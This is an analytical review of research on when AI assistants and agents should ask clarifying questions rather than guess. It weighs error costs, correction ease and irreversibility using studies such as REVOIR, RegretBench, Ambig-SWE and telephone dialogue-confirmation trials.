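Another of their results still helps estimate p. When every reading of the AmbigQA questions counted equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18 points, from 22.7% to 40.8%. When readings counted in proportion to how often annotators had chosen them, the gain was only 10 points, from 51.8% to 61.8%. Usually one reading is much more common than the others, and a model that guesses tends to pick it. A test that weights all readings equally therefore makes guessing look worse than it would be for typical users.

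But a measure of doubt doesn't include the consequences of a wrong guess. Suppose one request has two equally likely readings and a wrong guess wastes 30 seconds, while another has a 90% likely reading and a wrong guess wastes 396 seconds on average. The first request is more ambiguous, but guessing wastes an average of 15 seconds on it and about 40 on the second. If asking a question takes 20 seconds, the assistant should guess on the first request and ask about the second.

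In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) reintroduce the stakes into the decision to ask. Their method estimates how good the best action is now and how good the best action would be after a reply, averaged over the possible replies. The assistant asks the question when the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. They tested this on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores after subtracting the penalties for its questions.

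| Price per question | Their method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The method beat the alternatives when the penalty for asking a question was low, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives separately for each penalty. It lost when the penalty was high. They write that it adapts to high penalties by stopping early, but at the highest penalty it evidently didn't stop early enough, since a program that asked no questions scored better.

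### Letting the user correct the answer

In both of these tests, the assistant's answer ends the conversation, so the user can't correct a wrong guess. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares this setup with one in which the user can reply to a wrong answer. Its method, REVOIR, lists five things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates how the user would reply to a question and, where corrections are possible, how the user would correct an answer. It asks only if it estimates that asking is better than answering right away.

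The test used ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user who had one reading in mind. Messages up to a certain length carried no penalty, and the table shows three of the length limits tried with Llama 3.1 8B. All figures are averages per conversation.

| Free words per message (assistant / user) | Questions, no corrections possible | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
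| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 250 / 125 | 4.43 | 2.23 | 1.32 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, and its answers were slightly better at all three limits. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that it needed fewer questions and corrections in total, but this is true only at the two longer limits. At the shortest, the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The other methods they tested asked more questions when corrections were possible. One that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level went from 3.9 questions to 9.9.

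This is the most direct evidence that an assistant should ask less when the user can correct it. It probably overstates how much less, because the simulated user was unusually good at spotting wrong answers. When people read some of the conversations and played the user, they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Six of the accepted answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the user's intended meaning, even though the people had that meaning in front of them. A real user's d may therefore be well below the simulated user's.

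More reasoning alone does not teach a model to weigh a wrong guess against a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason about whether to ask or answer. Above the low reasoning setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve.

### How people weigh doubt and cost

If people already choose sensibly between asking a question and risking a wrong guess, developers could copy them. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues tested whether people do this in two experiments (*Act or Clarify?*, 2026). In the first, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks "What drinks do you have?" They could list every drink, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The scenarios varied whether the bar had four drinks or eight, and whether the customer was equally likely to want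 a cocktail or a soft drink or almost certainly wanted one of the two.

When there were eight drinks, people asked more often if the customer's preference was uncertain. Uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked with four drinks, where they listed all the drinks instead.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this by expected regret, which is the expected loss from answering now rather than with full knowledge of what the customer wants. A short list scores 1 if it is of the right kind and 0 if it is of the wrong kind, while a full list scores 1 minus the effort of giving it. From people's choices, they estimated that effort at 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four. The chance that the customer wants the less likely kind came out at 49% in the uncertain case and 17% in the other. Putting these averages into their formula gives the following.

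| | Best answer without asking | Expected loss | Predicted share who ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, preference uncertain | list everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, preference nearly certain | list one kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, preference uncertain | list everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, preference nearly certain | list everything | 0.11 | 44% |

The formula fitted the share of people who asked, but not all their other choices. When people listed only one kind of drink without knowing the preference, they tended to pick the kind the description mentioned last.

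If the employee needs 10 seconds to read a second chart, drawing both takes less of their time than a guess (12 seconds) or a question (20 seconds), even in the case most favourable to guessing. With eight possible charts, drawing them all would be a poor choice, as listing every drink was for the bartender.

The second experiment tested requests for action. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Other scenarios risked a serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. About 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take each action.

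People rated asking about 20 points higher when there were two possible actions than when there was one, but a third made no difference. Surprisingly, they rated it only about 4 points higher when a mistake would do more harm. Even when a mistake was trivial, a second possible action raised the rating by 19 points, although opening the wrong cabinet takes hardly longer than asking which one to open.

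The chart formula would put far more weight on the stakes. Perhaps people ask partly out of politeness, or they might behave differently in a real kitchen, since moving a slider has no real consequences. Either way, human habits are a doubtful standard for an assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, and they fitted their formula only to the first experiment. They also note that there is no common unit for comparing the time wasted by a long answer with the possibly irreversible damage of a broken door.

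### Can the assistant estimate its chance of being right?

The methods described here mostly get the formula's value for p from the language model. Dong and colleagues found the models' stated probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnoses, where a wrong answer matters more.

Overconfidence wastes more time than underconfidence. For example, when 60% of corrections work, the break-even p is 0.875, so an assistant that estimates its chance of being right at 95% will guess. If its real chance is 70%, guessing takes 48 seconds on average, 28 more than the 20 seconds a question takes. An assistant that estimates 70% when its real chance is 95% will ask, which takes 12 seconds longer than the 8 seconds a guess would take on average.

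A company could estimate p from its own records by counting how often employees corrected a calendar chart. But an unnoticed error looks the same in the records as a right guess. If 70% of guesses are right and employees notice half of the wrong ones, 85% of the charts go uncorrected. The records would therefore overstate the assistant's accuracy most where people check least, which is also where a wrong guess does the most harm.

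### Different users, different costs

The same request can come from employees in different situations. One at a desk might answer "Calendar or fiscal?" in 10 seconds, while another on a phone between meetings might not see the question for an hour. The harm from a wrong guess varies even more. If the chart is for a quick look and an unnoticed error wastes 10 seconds instead of an hour, guessing loses an average of 11 seconds instead of 119, and the assistant should guess.

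LookOut let users state their preferences, but people can be wrong about what they prefer. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people said urgency mattered most in deciding whether they wanted an AI to draft an email, but their actual choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take to write. Systems built on their stated preferences did worse than systems that ignored them. An employee who says "never ask me anything" may likewise be wrong about which questions would have saved them time. Measuring how long people take to answer questions and make corrections would be better, though it wouldn't reveal the harm from errors they missed.

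Adding up seconds also doesn't show whose time is lost. The employee saves the 20 seconds, but a colleague may spend the hour redoing the forecast, so a setting that suits the employee could be bad for the company.

### Vague questions and long lists of questions

A question is worth q only if the reply resolves some of the ambiguity. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table covering 2018 and 2019. One assistant replies, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request in slightly different words, and the assistant wrongly answers 131,028. The assistant trained with the paper's method asks, "Which period are you asking about?", learns that it is 2019, and correctly answers 73,260.

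The vague question does not change p, so the user spends time on the question and then on the guess as well. When 60% of corrections work, the total is 20 + 48 = 68 seconds, which is longer than either asking a good question or guessing at once. Several good questions can also take more time than they save. If the assistant asks about the quarter, the regions and the currency at 20 seconds each, the questions take 60 seconds. Unless the second and third answers prevent errors of their own, the employee would have been better off with the 48-second guess.

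Clarifying questions often prevent very few wrong guesses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. Without examples from other users, REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as an assistant that always asked, while asking roughly one-eleventh as many questions.

### When a wrong draft is useful

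The formula counts a wrong guess only as a loss, which assumes that the employee already knew what they wanted. Someone who hasn't decided between totals and regions can't usefully answer a question about it, but they can react to a draft. If asked, they may pick one at random and change their mind once they see the chart, in which case the question took time without preventing a wrong chart.

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) note the same pattern among people who hire online workers for small tasks. They often start with only a loose idea of what they need, and refine their instructions after seeing incorrect work. An earlier study called this "understanding through failure". Petridis and colleagues recommend that AI systems produce rough drafts to help users discover what they want. Their study supports this idea but didn't test it, because the 16 professionals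 who took part only wrote instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI, and didn't use any drafts.

REVOIR formalizes the argument by giving an answer credit for the correction it may bring, just as it gives a question credit for the reply. A correction can carry more information than a reply. The question "Calendar or fiscal?" gets a one-word reply, but an employee looking at the wrong chart may type "Fiscal, and take out the returns", which includes a change the assistant had not asked about.

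To include this in the chart example, let v be the time an early draft saves the employee in working out what they want, compared with answering a question first. The assistant should then guess when (1 − p)L − v < q. If 60% of corrections work, guessing is better only when v is more than 28 seconds. That seems plausible for a user exploring the figures but unlikely for one filling in a standard monthly report.

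A question can sometimes help users work out what they want, just as a draft can. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), 24 people made images with ChatGPT and with a tool that offered a choice of refinements. One participant said offering options "also helps the user understand what they want the system to do". Seven participants said the options gave them directions they would not have considered, such as an Aztec style for someone who had asked for Mexican art. Correcting ChatGPT's images in free text was less reliable. Four participants said it changed things they wanted to keep, and five said it ignored specific instructions. A wrong draft also stays in the transcript, where it can mislead the assistant later.

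A wrong draft is less useful the later it arrives. Petridis and colleagues note that quick trial and error stops working when the AI needs hours or days to produce a result. If an assistant spends three hours on a market report that covers the wrong quarter, the user has to wait three more for a corrected one. Even if only a tenth of that wait counts as lost time, a wrong guess wastes at least 18 minutes, so a 20-second question is worth asking unless the guess is more than about 98% likely to be right. A one-page outline after the first few minutes would let the user correct the quarter before the assistant had done most of the work.

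## What makes a wrong guess easy or hard to correct

A wrong guess is easy to correct when the assistant produces it quickly, the user can see what the assistant assumed, the user can tell that the assumption is wrong, and somebody can undo the result. A sales chart in a chat window can meet all four conditions. The assistant draws it in five seconds and captions it "Assuming the calendar quarter", the employee knows they wanted the fiscal quarter, and nobody else has seen the chart. Guessing did better than asking in a case like this, where the user notices every error and every correction works, but it looks worse when any of the four conditions fails.

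### Changing one condition at a time

If the chart took as long to produce as the three-hour market report, the assistant could reduce the time lost to a wrong guess by stating its assumption before starting ("I'll use January to March"). That would help only if the employee were still at the screen to correct it.

Now suppose the assistant answers quickly but its assumption is hard to see. The employee asks for last quarter's total instead of a chart, and the assistant replies "$4.2 million". An attentive reader could notice that April is missing from a chart with months along the bottom, but can't tell from a single number which months it covers. Stating the assumption is therefore more important in a short answer than in a detailed one.

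Some users can see the assumption but can't judge it. Suppose a manager asks a new employee for last quarter's sales, and the employee passes the request on to the assistant. The assistant captions its chart "Assuming the calendar quarter", but the employee doesn't know whether the manager meant the calendar or fiscal quarter. A clarifying question would fail for the same reason. The assistant would do better to draw both charts, or to check which months the manager's earlier reports cover.

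Finally, suppose the employee types "Chart last quarter's sales and email it to our investors." The chart still takes five seconds to make, and its clear caption lets the employee spot the mistake at once. They type "No, I meant the fiscal quarter" and get the right chart. But the investors already have the wrong one, and some may have acted on it. The caption doesn't help the investors, because they can't know which quarter the employee meant.

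If an employee asks an assistant to email a chart of a quarter's figures but doesn't make clear which quarter, the assistant can guess the quarter, show the employee the chart, and ask before sending it. The assistant can easily redraw the chart if the guess is wrong, but it can't unsend the email. Asking at that point also lets the employee see the figures before answering.

### Four forms of response

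When the chart stays in the chat, as it usually does, the assistant can respond in several ways without making the employee wait for an answer. These responses differ mainly in what the employee has to do next.

| Response | If the employee wanted January to March | If the employee wanted February to April |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | use the chart | notice the missing month, type a correction, wait |
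| Guess with stated assumption | read the caption | read the caption, type a correction, wait |
| Both charts | pick one | pick one |
| Guess followed by a question | read the question, perhaps type "yes" | type "fiscal", wait |

A stated assumption is nearly always better than a silent guess. The exception is a reply with so many stated assumptions that the user skips them all. If a chart also has notes on currency, returns, regions, rounding and time zone, the user could miss the note about the quarter, just as if it weren't there.

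If the assistant responds to an ambiguous request with two charts, the employee doesn't have to correct a wrong guess, but the ambiguity may return later. Suppose the employee copies one chart into a slide and then types "Split it by region". The assistant has no record of which chart they copied, so it has to split both or ask the question it avoided earlier.

A question after the guess ("Here is January to March. Did you want the fiscal quarter instead?") is harder to overlook than a caption, and an employee who is happy with the chart can ignore the question. But if the software pauses until the user replies, the employee has to answer even when the guess was right, which saves little compared with answering a question at the start.

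### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone enquiry systems faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when speech recognition was so poor that the systems often had to guess what callers had said. With explicit confirmation, the system asks a question only to check its guess, such as "Did you say Boston?" With implicit confirmation, it includes the guess in its next question, such as "When do you want to fly to Boston?" A caller who said Boston can answer with a time and needs no extra turn, but a caller who said Austin has to object to part of the question instead of answering it.

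In *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, Danieli and Gerbino compared two systems that gave Italian train times over the telephone. One confirmed each item explicitly and the other mostly implicitly. They ran two trials in 1993, the first with twenty people who had never used such a service and the second with fifteen of their laboratory's staff. The software correctly understood 51% of what the newcomers said and 59% of what the staff said.

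| | Newcomers, explicit | Newcomers, implicit | Staff, explicit | Staff, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Turns per call | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Length of call | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
| Time per success | 6 min 46 s | 6 min 32 s | 5 min 20 s | 3 min 35 s |

The last row is the length of a call divided by the success rate, which is roughly the total time a caller would spend if they rang again after every failure. Implicit confirmation saved newcomers almost no time overall, because the extra failures offset the shorter calls, but it saved staff a third of their time. We would expect this if guessing becomes more worthwhile as guesses become more accurate, although the staff were probably also better at handling the system's mistakes.

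Other differences between the systems confound the comparison. The explicit system also answered questions about sleeping cars and fares, which lengthened its calls, and the implicit system gave up after three requests to repeat something. The last row also counts lost time as the only harm from a failed call. In one of Danieli and Gerbino's examples, the system hears "Merano" when the caller says "Milano". A caller who missed that mistake could end up at the station with the wrong train times, and the success rate doesn't separate such callers from those who got no answer.

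Implicit confirmation also makes errors harder to correct. In *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999) counted the words in callers' replies in 443 exchanges with two Dutch timetable systems.

| | System's guess was right | System's guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 1.7 words | 3.4 words |
| Implicit confirmation | 3.2 words | 7.1 words |

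Callers used about twice as many words to correct a wrong implicit confirmation as a wrong explicit one. They said nothing after 10% of wrong implicit confirmations and 3% of wrong explicit ones, though there were only 29 wrong implicit confirmations. Krahmer and colleagues excluded cases in which the caller accepted a wrong guess, so their figures describe how people correct errors they have noticed, not how often they notice them.

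They suggest that a system should confirm implicitly while the call is going well and switch to explicit confirmation when the caller starts correcting it. One reason is that errors cluster. They cite earlier work in which a recognition error followed 16% of correct recognitions and 44% of errors. Repairs in ChatGPT logs cluster too, so a chat assistant could similarly guess at first and ask more once the user corrects it.

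Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004) found in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when the dialogue had no errors, and explicit confirmation when an error occurred. But the system has to choose a style before it knows whether it has made an error.

People put in the machine's position often confirm their guesses implicitly. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze had human operators work from a speech recogniser's faulty output instead of the speaker's voice. When the output made little sense, they tended to ask a question about the task that tested their guess about the situation, rather than say they hadn't understood. Such a question moves the task forward if the guess is right and gives the speaker something specific to reject if it is wrong.

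A wrong guess shown in a caption should be easier to correct than one made by a telephone system, because the text stays on the screen and the user doesn't have to answer another question at the same time. But many assistants end their replies with an offer, such as "Here is your chart. Would you like it split by region?" Like "When do you want to fly to Boston?", this question invites an answer that takes the guess for granted. If the chart shows the wrong quarter and an employee types "yes", the second chart will repeat the mistake.

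### Corrections that arrive in the middle of a long task

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Each step can depend on an earlier assumption, so a late correction may mean redoing a lot of work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 30 actions to build a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

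They express the problem as a limit on the value of a late answer:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × [1 − C(t)]

Here V(0) is the value of learning the missing detail at the start, V(t) is its value at time t, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the detail. If the agent has spent ten actions reading files it needs for either kind of quarter, C is zero and the answer can be worth as much as at the start. After another 30 actions building the wrong table, C is 30/40, or 75%, and at most 25% of the value is left. The formula assumes that the dependent actions are irreversible. If the agent saved a copy of its work before it began the table, it can restore that copy and lose only the time.

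To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues removed a detail from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point during the agent's work, in a message that read like an afterthought from the user. The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a set of fairly short tasks that use software tools. The table gives the share of tasks the models completed in at least one of three attempts.

| When the agent got the missing detail | Goal missing | Data source missing |
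|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned the real goal 10% of the way through a task did nearly as well as one that had known it from the start. By 30%, three-quarters of the benefit was lost. These tasks normally took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action, and the agent needed to know the goal almost from the start. The benefit of learning the missing data source fell less steeply with delay, perhaps because the agent could sometimes find the right file by looking around. Each column covers at most 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows mean little.

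The results don't support the abstract's claim that supplying any kind of detail after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. Only late answers about the data source seem to have done harm. When the missing detail was the goal, the score was about the same with late answers as with none. On a set of code repairs with a missing rule or limit, agents that learned it 90% of the way through still succeeded on 68% of tasks, compared with 56% if they never learned it.

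A user who discovers late in a run that the agent misunderstood the goal may therefore do better to start again with a complete request than to correct the agent. On these tasks, a fresh run would succeed about 80% of the time, and a correction at the 70% mark about 39%. But starting again requires a whole new run, and it works only if the first run hasn't changed anything that matters. The messages in the experiment also didn't tell the agent to discard its earlier work, and a blunter correction, such as "Delete that table and start again from the fiscal months", might have worked better.

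The agents rarely asked in time. In another experiment, three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks that lacked a detail, and they could ask a simulated user about it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none |

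GPT-5.2 asked questions in about half of the sessions, although every task was missing something, so "over-clarifier" is a strange name for Gulati and colleagues to give it. Some of the gaps were harmless, so asking every time would also have been wrong. Timing is the more serious problem, because questions about the goal came long after the answers had lost most of their value. All three models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

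### How often coding agents ask

Programming is the best-studied use of agents. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real reports of software problems and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a summary too vague to work from. An agent then tried to fix the problem given the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and the option to question a simulated user who had the full report.

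Asking the simulated user questions raised the agents' success rate by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These results show that a silent guess is a poor response to a badly incomplete bug report, but not that asking is better than a guess the user can correct, because the simulated user never saw the agent's solution and so couldn't object to it.

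The instructions in that experiment told the agents that the user had hidden details and that they should ask for them. A separate test mixed full reports with summaries and let the agent decide whether to ask questions. Its instructions either mentioned questions neutrally or told the agent that its success depended on asking them.

| Model | Failed to ask about a summary (neutral) | Asked about a full report (neutral) | Failed to ask about a summary (strong) | Asked about a full report (strong) |
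|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate, but it mostly made Llama ask about everything. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when strongly encouraged to ask more, and Qwen never asked. A developer therefore can't rely on one standard sentence to set the right rate of questions for every model.

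The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and then asked only what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen, when forced to ask, roughly six, yet they got nearly the same amount of information. Reading first can be compatible with the finding that agents should ask within the first few actions, because reading code commits the agent to nothing. It can read for a while and still ask before it writes anything. *Asking What Matters* (2026) offers another way to cut unnecessary questions. It measures how much each kind of missing information affects success on programming tasks and uses the results to train models to ask about the kinds that matter.

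Asking questions didn't make the agents faster. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't. But the count stops when the agent submits its solution, so it leaves out the time a real user would spend finding and explaining the faults in a wrong solution.

### How often users step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns lasted when people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for their own work. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user could usually see a wrong guess within a minute. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 40 minutes, long enough for a wrong guess to waste a lot of work.

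Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers, and were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. They seem to have switched from checking every action in advance to watching for mistakes, which works well as long as they keep watching and the mistakes can be undone.

Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of the interruptions and changed the requirements in 5%. If those shares are the same for new and experienced users, people interrupted Claude to correct or inform it in roughly 2–3% of turns. This is a minimum for corrections, because it excludes those made after Claude finishes, such as "that's the wrong file."

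Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Of Claude's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to ask for approval before acting. Claude itself categorized the stops and interruptions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

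A separate sample from Anthropic's wider business customers suggests that most mistakes by agents are reversible. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If these actions were spread evenly, more than half of 100-action tasks would contain at least one. They probably cluster in particular kinds of work, such as customer service, where an agent needs to ask far more often than the average suggests.

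### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI issued the current version on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

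For low-risk tasks, OpenAI's Model Spec favours guessing and stating the assumption. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, the Spec also favours covering more than one reading of an ambiguous request where possible.

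There is more reason to ask a question when the next step would be hard to undo. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user tells the model to find chicken pad thai nearby and order it if it costs less than $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should find a restaurant and then, before ordering, ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without mentioning the allergy is wrong, and so is adding the note without asking, which may look cautious but reveals private medical information to the restaurant.

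OpenAI (2025) made a similar point about misunderstood instructions in the October 2025 version, using the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. Moving the files into a folder would be a safe guess even if the user had wanted them deleted.

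The 2026 version lets users override more of this caution by making the instruction to control and communicate side effects a user-level principle, which they can explicitly set aside. An employee could tell the model to email the chart without checking, even though investors would bear part of the harm if the chart were wrong. OpenAI warns that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so it is a guide to what the company wants and not evidence of what the models do.

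Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and encourages other developers to do the same. thezvi notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on character and virtue than on the rules of action found in the Model Spec. That approach relies more on the model's judgment about when to ask.

Thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. The allergy example fits this complaint, since a wrong guess could kill someone and asking takes seconds. Emailing the sales chart to one colleague would be a better test. The assistant can't unsend the email, but a second one would correct a wrong guess in a minute, so it could reasonably send the chart and state its assumption in the first line.

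## How to score a whole conversation

An ask-or-answer label gives a question that resolves the ambiguity immediately the same credit as the first of five questions that never resolve it. Ta and colleagues built RegretBench to score the conversation up to and including the assistant's answer.

Each of its 6,664 items contains a question such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", a list of things the user might mean, and the features that distinguish them, such as the country. The software picks one meaning at random, and GPT-5 Nano plays a user who has that meaning in mind. The assistant sees only the question and can ask up to five questions of its own before it must answer.

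The software checks whether each of the assistant's questions matches one of the listed features. If the assistant asks which country, the simulated user names it, and the software rules out the forts in other countries. If a question matches no feature, such as "Could you tell me more?", the software rules out no forts and the assistant loses points.

### Reward and regret

The reward for one conversation is

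R = U − C − P

- U is 1 if the assistant settles on the right meaning and 0 if it doesn't.
- C is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) the assistant writes, multiplied by a fixed price.
- P is the sum of the penalties. The assistant loses points for questions that match no feature, for questions it asks after the meaning is clear, and for failing to answer in time. It also loses points when the simulated user is vague, contradicts itself, changes the subject or refuses to reply.

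Ta and colleagues then compare the model with a reference planner, a program that picks features to ask about from the list instead of writing its own questions. Regret is the planner's average reward minus the model's. Normalized regret divides this difference by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A model scores 0 if it matches the planner, 1 if it matches the best immediate answer, and above 1 if it does worse than that answer.

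Regret adds little information beyond the average reward. For 15 of the 16 entries in the main results, reward and regret add up to between 0.995 and 0.998, so the planner is almost perfect and the two measures rank the models in nearly the same order. The planner also seems to be penalized very little for the words it uses, so a model that has to write real sentences can't reach zero regret.

### Similar success, different rewards

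| Model | Success | Questions | Cost of words | Penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 |

Ta and colleagues use K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, to show that a model can often find the right meaning and still handle the conversation badly. (The parts of its reward add up to −4.32, so one of the printed figures is slightly off.) But the gap is suspiciously large. K2-Think asked about 3.4 times as many questions as GPT-4.1, yet its penalty for words was 40 times as large. The word count may have included its reasoning. The three models that ran both with and without reasoning had slightly lower word penalties with it, so their counts evidently left out the hidden reasoning. If K2-Think's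 count included it, most of the negative reward comes from text that a user might never have to read.

Llama 4 Scout is a better example because it found the right meaning as often as GPT-4.1 but asked almost twice as many questions, and its reward was a third lower. The tie between Gemini and GPT-4.1 depends on how heavily the reward penalizes words. Gemini was right more often but wrote more, so it would have come first with a smaller penalty.

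Two models also talked to less helpful simulated users.

| | Cooperative user | Vague user | Contradictory user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reward | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, success | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, reward | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, success | 77% | 77% | 77% |

With the contradictory user, Llama succeeded as often as before but asked 2.5 questions instead of 1.6. The extra words account for over three-quarters of its lost reward, which a success rate alone would not have shown. Some of the remaining loss is unfair to the assistant, since it loses points for replies it didn't write.

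### The guesses RegretBench leaves out

A RegretBench conversation ends with the assistant's first answer. If the assistant gives the location of the fort in Curaçao when the user meant the one in Ghana, the user can't correct it. A wrong guess that the user could have quickly corrected therefore scores no higher than one that leads the user to travel to the wrong continent.

The choice of items also favors asking over guessing. Ta and colleagues removed questions with one dominant meaning, such as "What is Neymar known for?", because asking for clarification would be unnatural, and they removed questions that were already clear. An assistant that opens every conversation with a question is therefore never tested on a request where doing so would plainly be a nuisance.

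For the questions that remain, the software treats every meaning as equally likely, which makes guessing look worse than it would be for typical users. If asking lowers the reward by 0.1 and always works, it scores 0.9, while a guess between two equally likely meanings scores 0.5 on average. Guessing the more common meaning would also score 0.9 if nine in ten users intended it. Ta and colleagues could correct for this without running new conversations by reporting the reward for each meaning separately and weighting it by how often people intend that meaning.

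Even with these rules, guessing at once in product search, where the user's request fits several products, would have scored about as well as the best of three models. Normalized regret, where lower is better, was 0.99 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.07 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The penalty for asking a question counts the assistant's words but not the user's effort in answering. Adding the caption "Assuming the calendar quarter" lowers the reward because it makes the reply longer, and the score leaves out the benefit of an easier correction.

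### Changing the price of a question

The right penalties for asking questions and giving long answers differ between users. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore tell the assistant the penalties before it responds. Their reward is an accuracy score out of 100, minus α for each question and β for each word of the final answer. They also tested one model, Gemma 2 9B, on the same items under two conditions, one where it had to answer directly and one where it had to ask first. The rewards below are averages over several combinations of α and β.

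| | Accuracy, answers directly | Accuracy, asks first | Reward, answers directly | Reward, asks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts, ambiguous | 52.3 | 62.7 | 42.4 | 45.5 |
| Company accounts, clear | 71.5 | 68.9 | 56.9 | 46.9 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 14.3 | 16.3 | 1.3 | −9.6 |

Asking for clarification was worthwhile on the ambiguous questions about company accounts but not on those from AmbigQA. This is probably because the model was given the accounts but had to answer the AmbigQA questions from memory. Clarifying which film the user means doesn't help if the model can't supply the release date.

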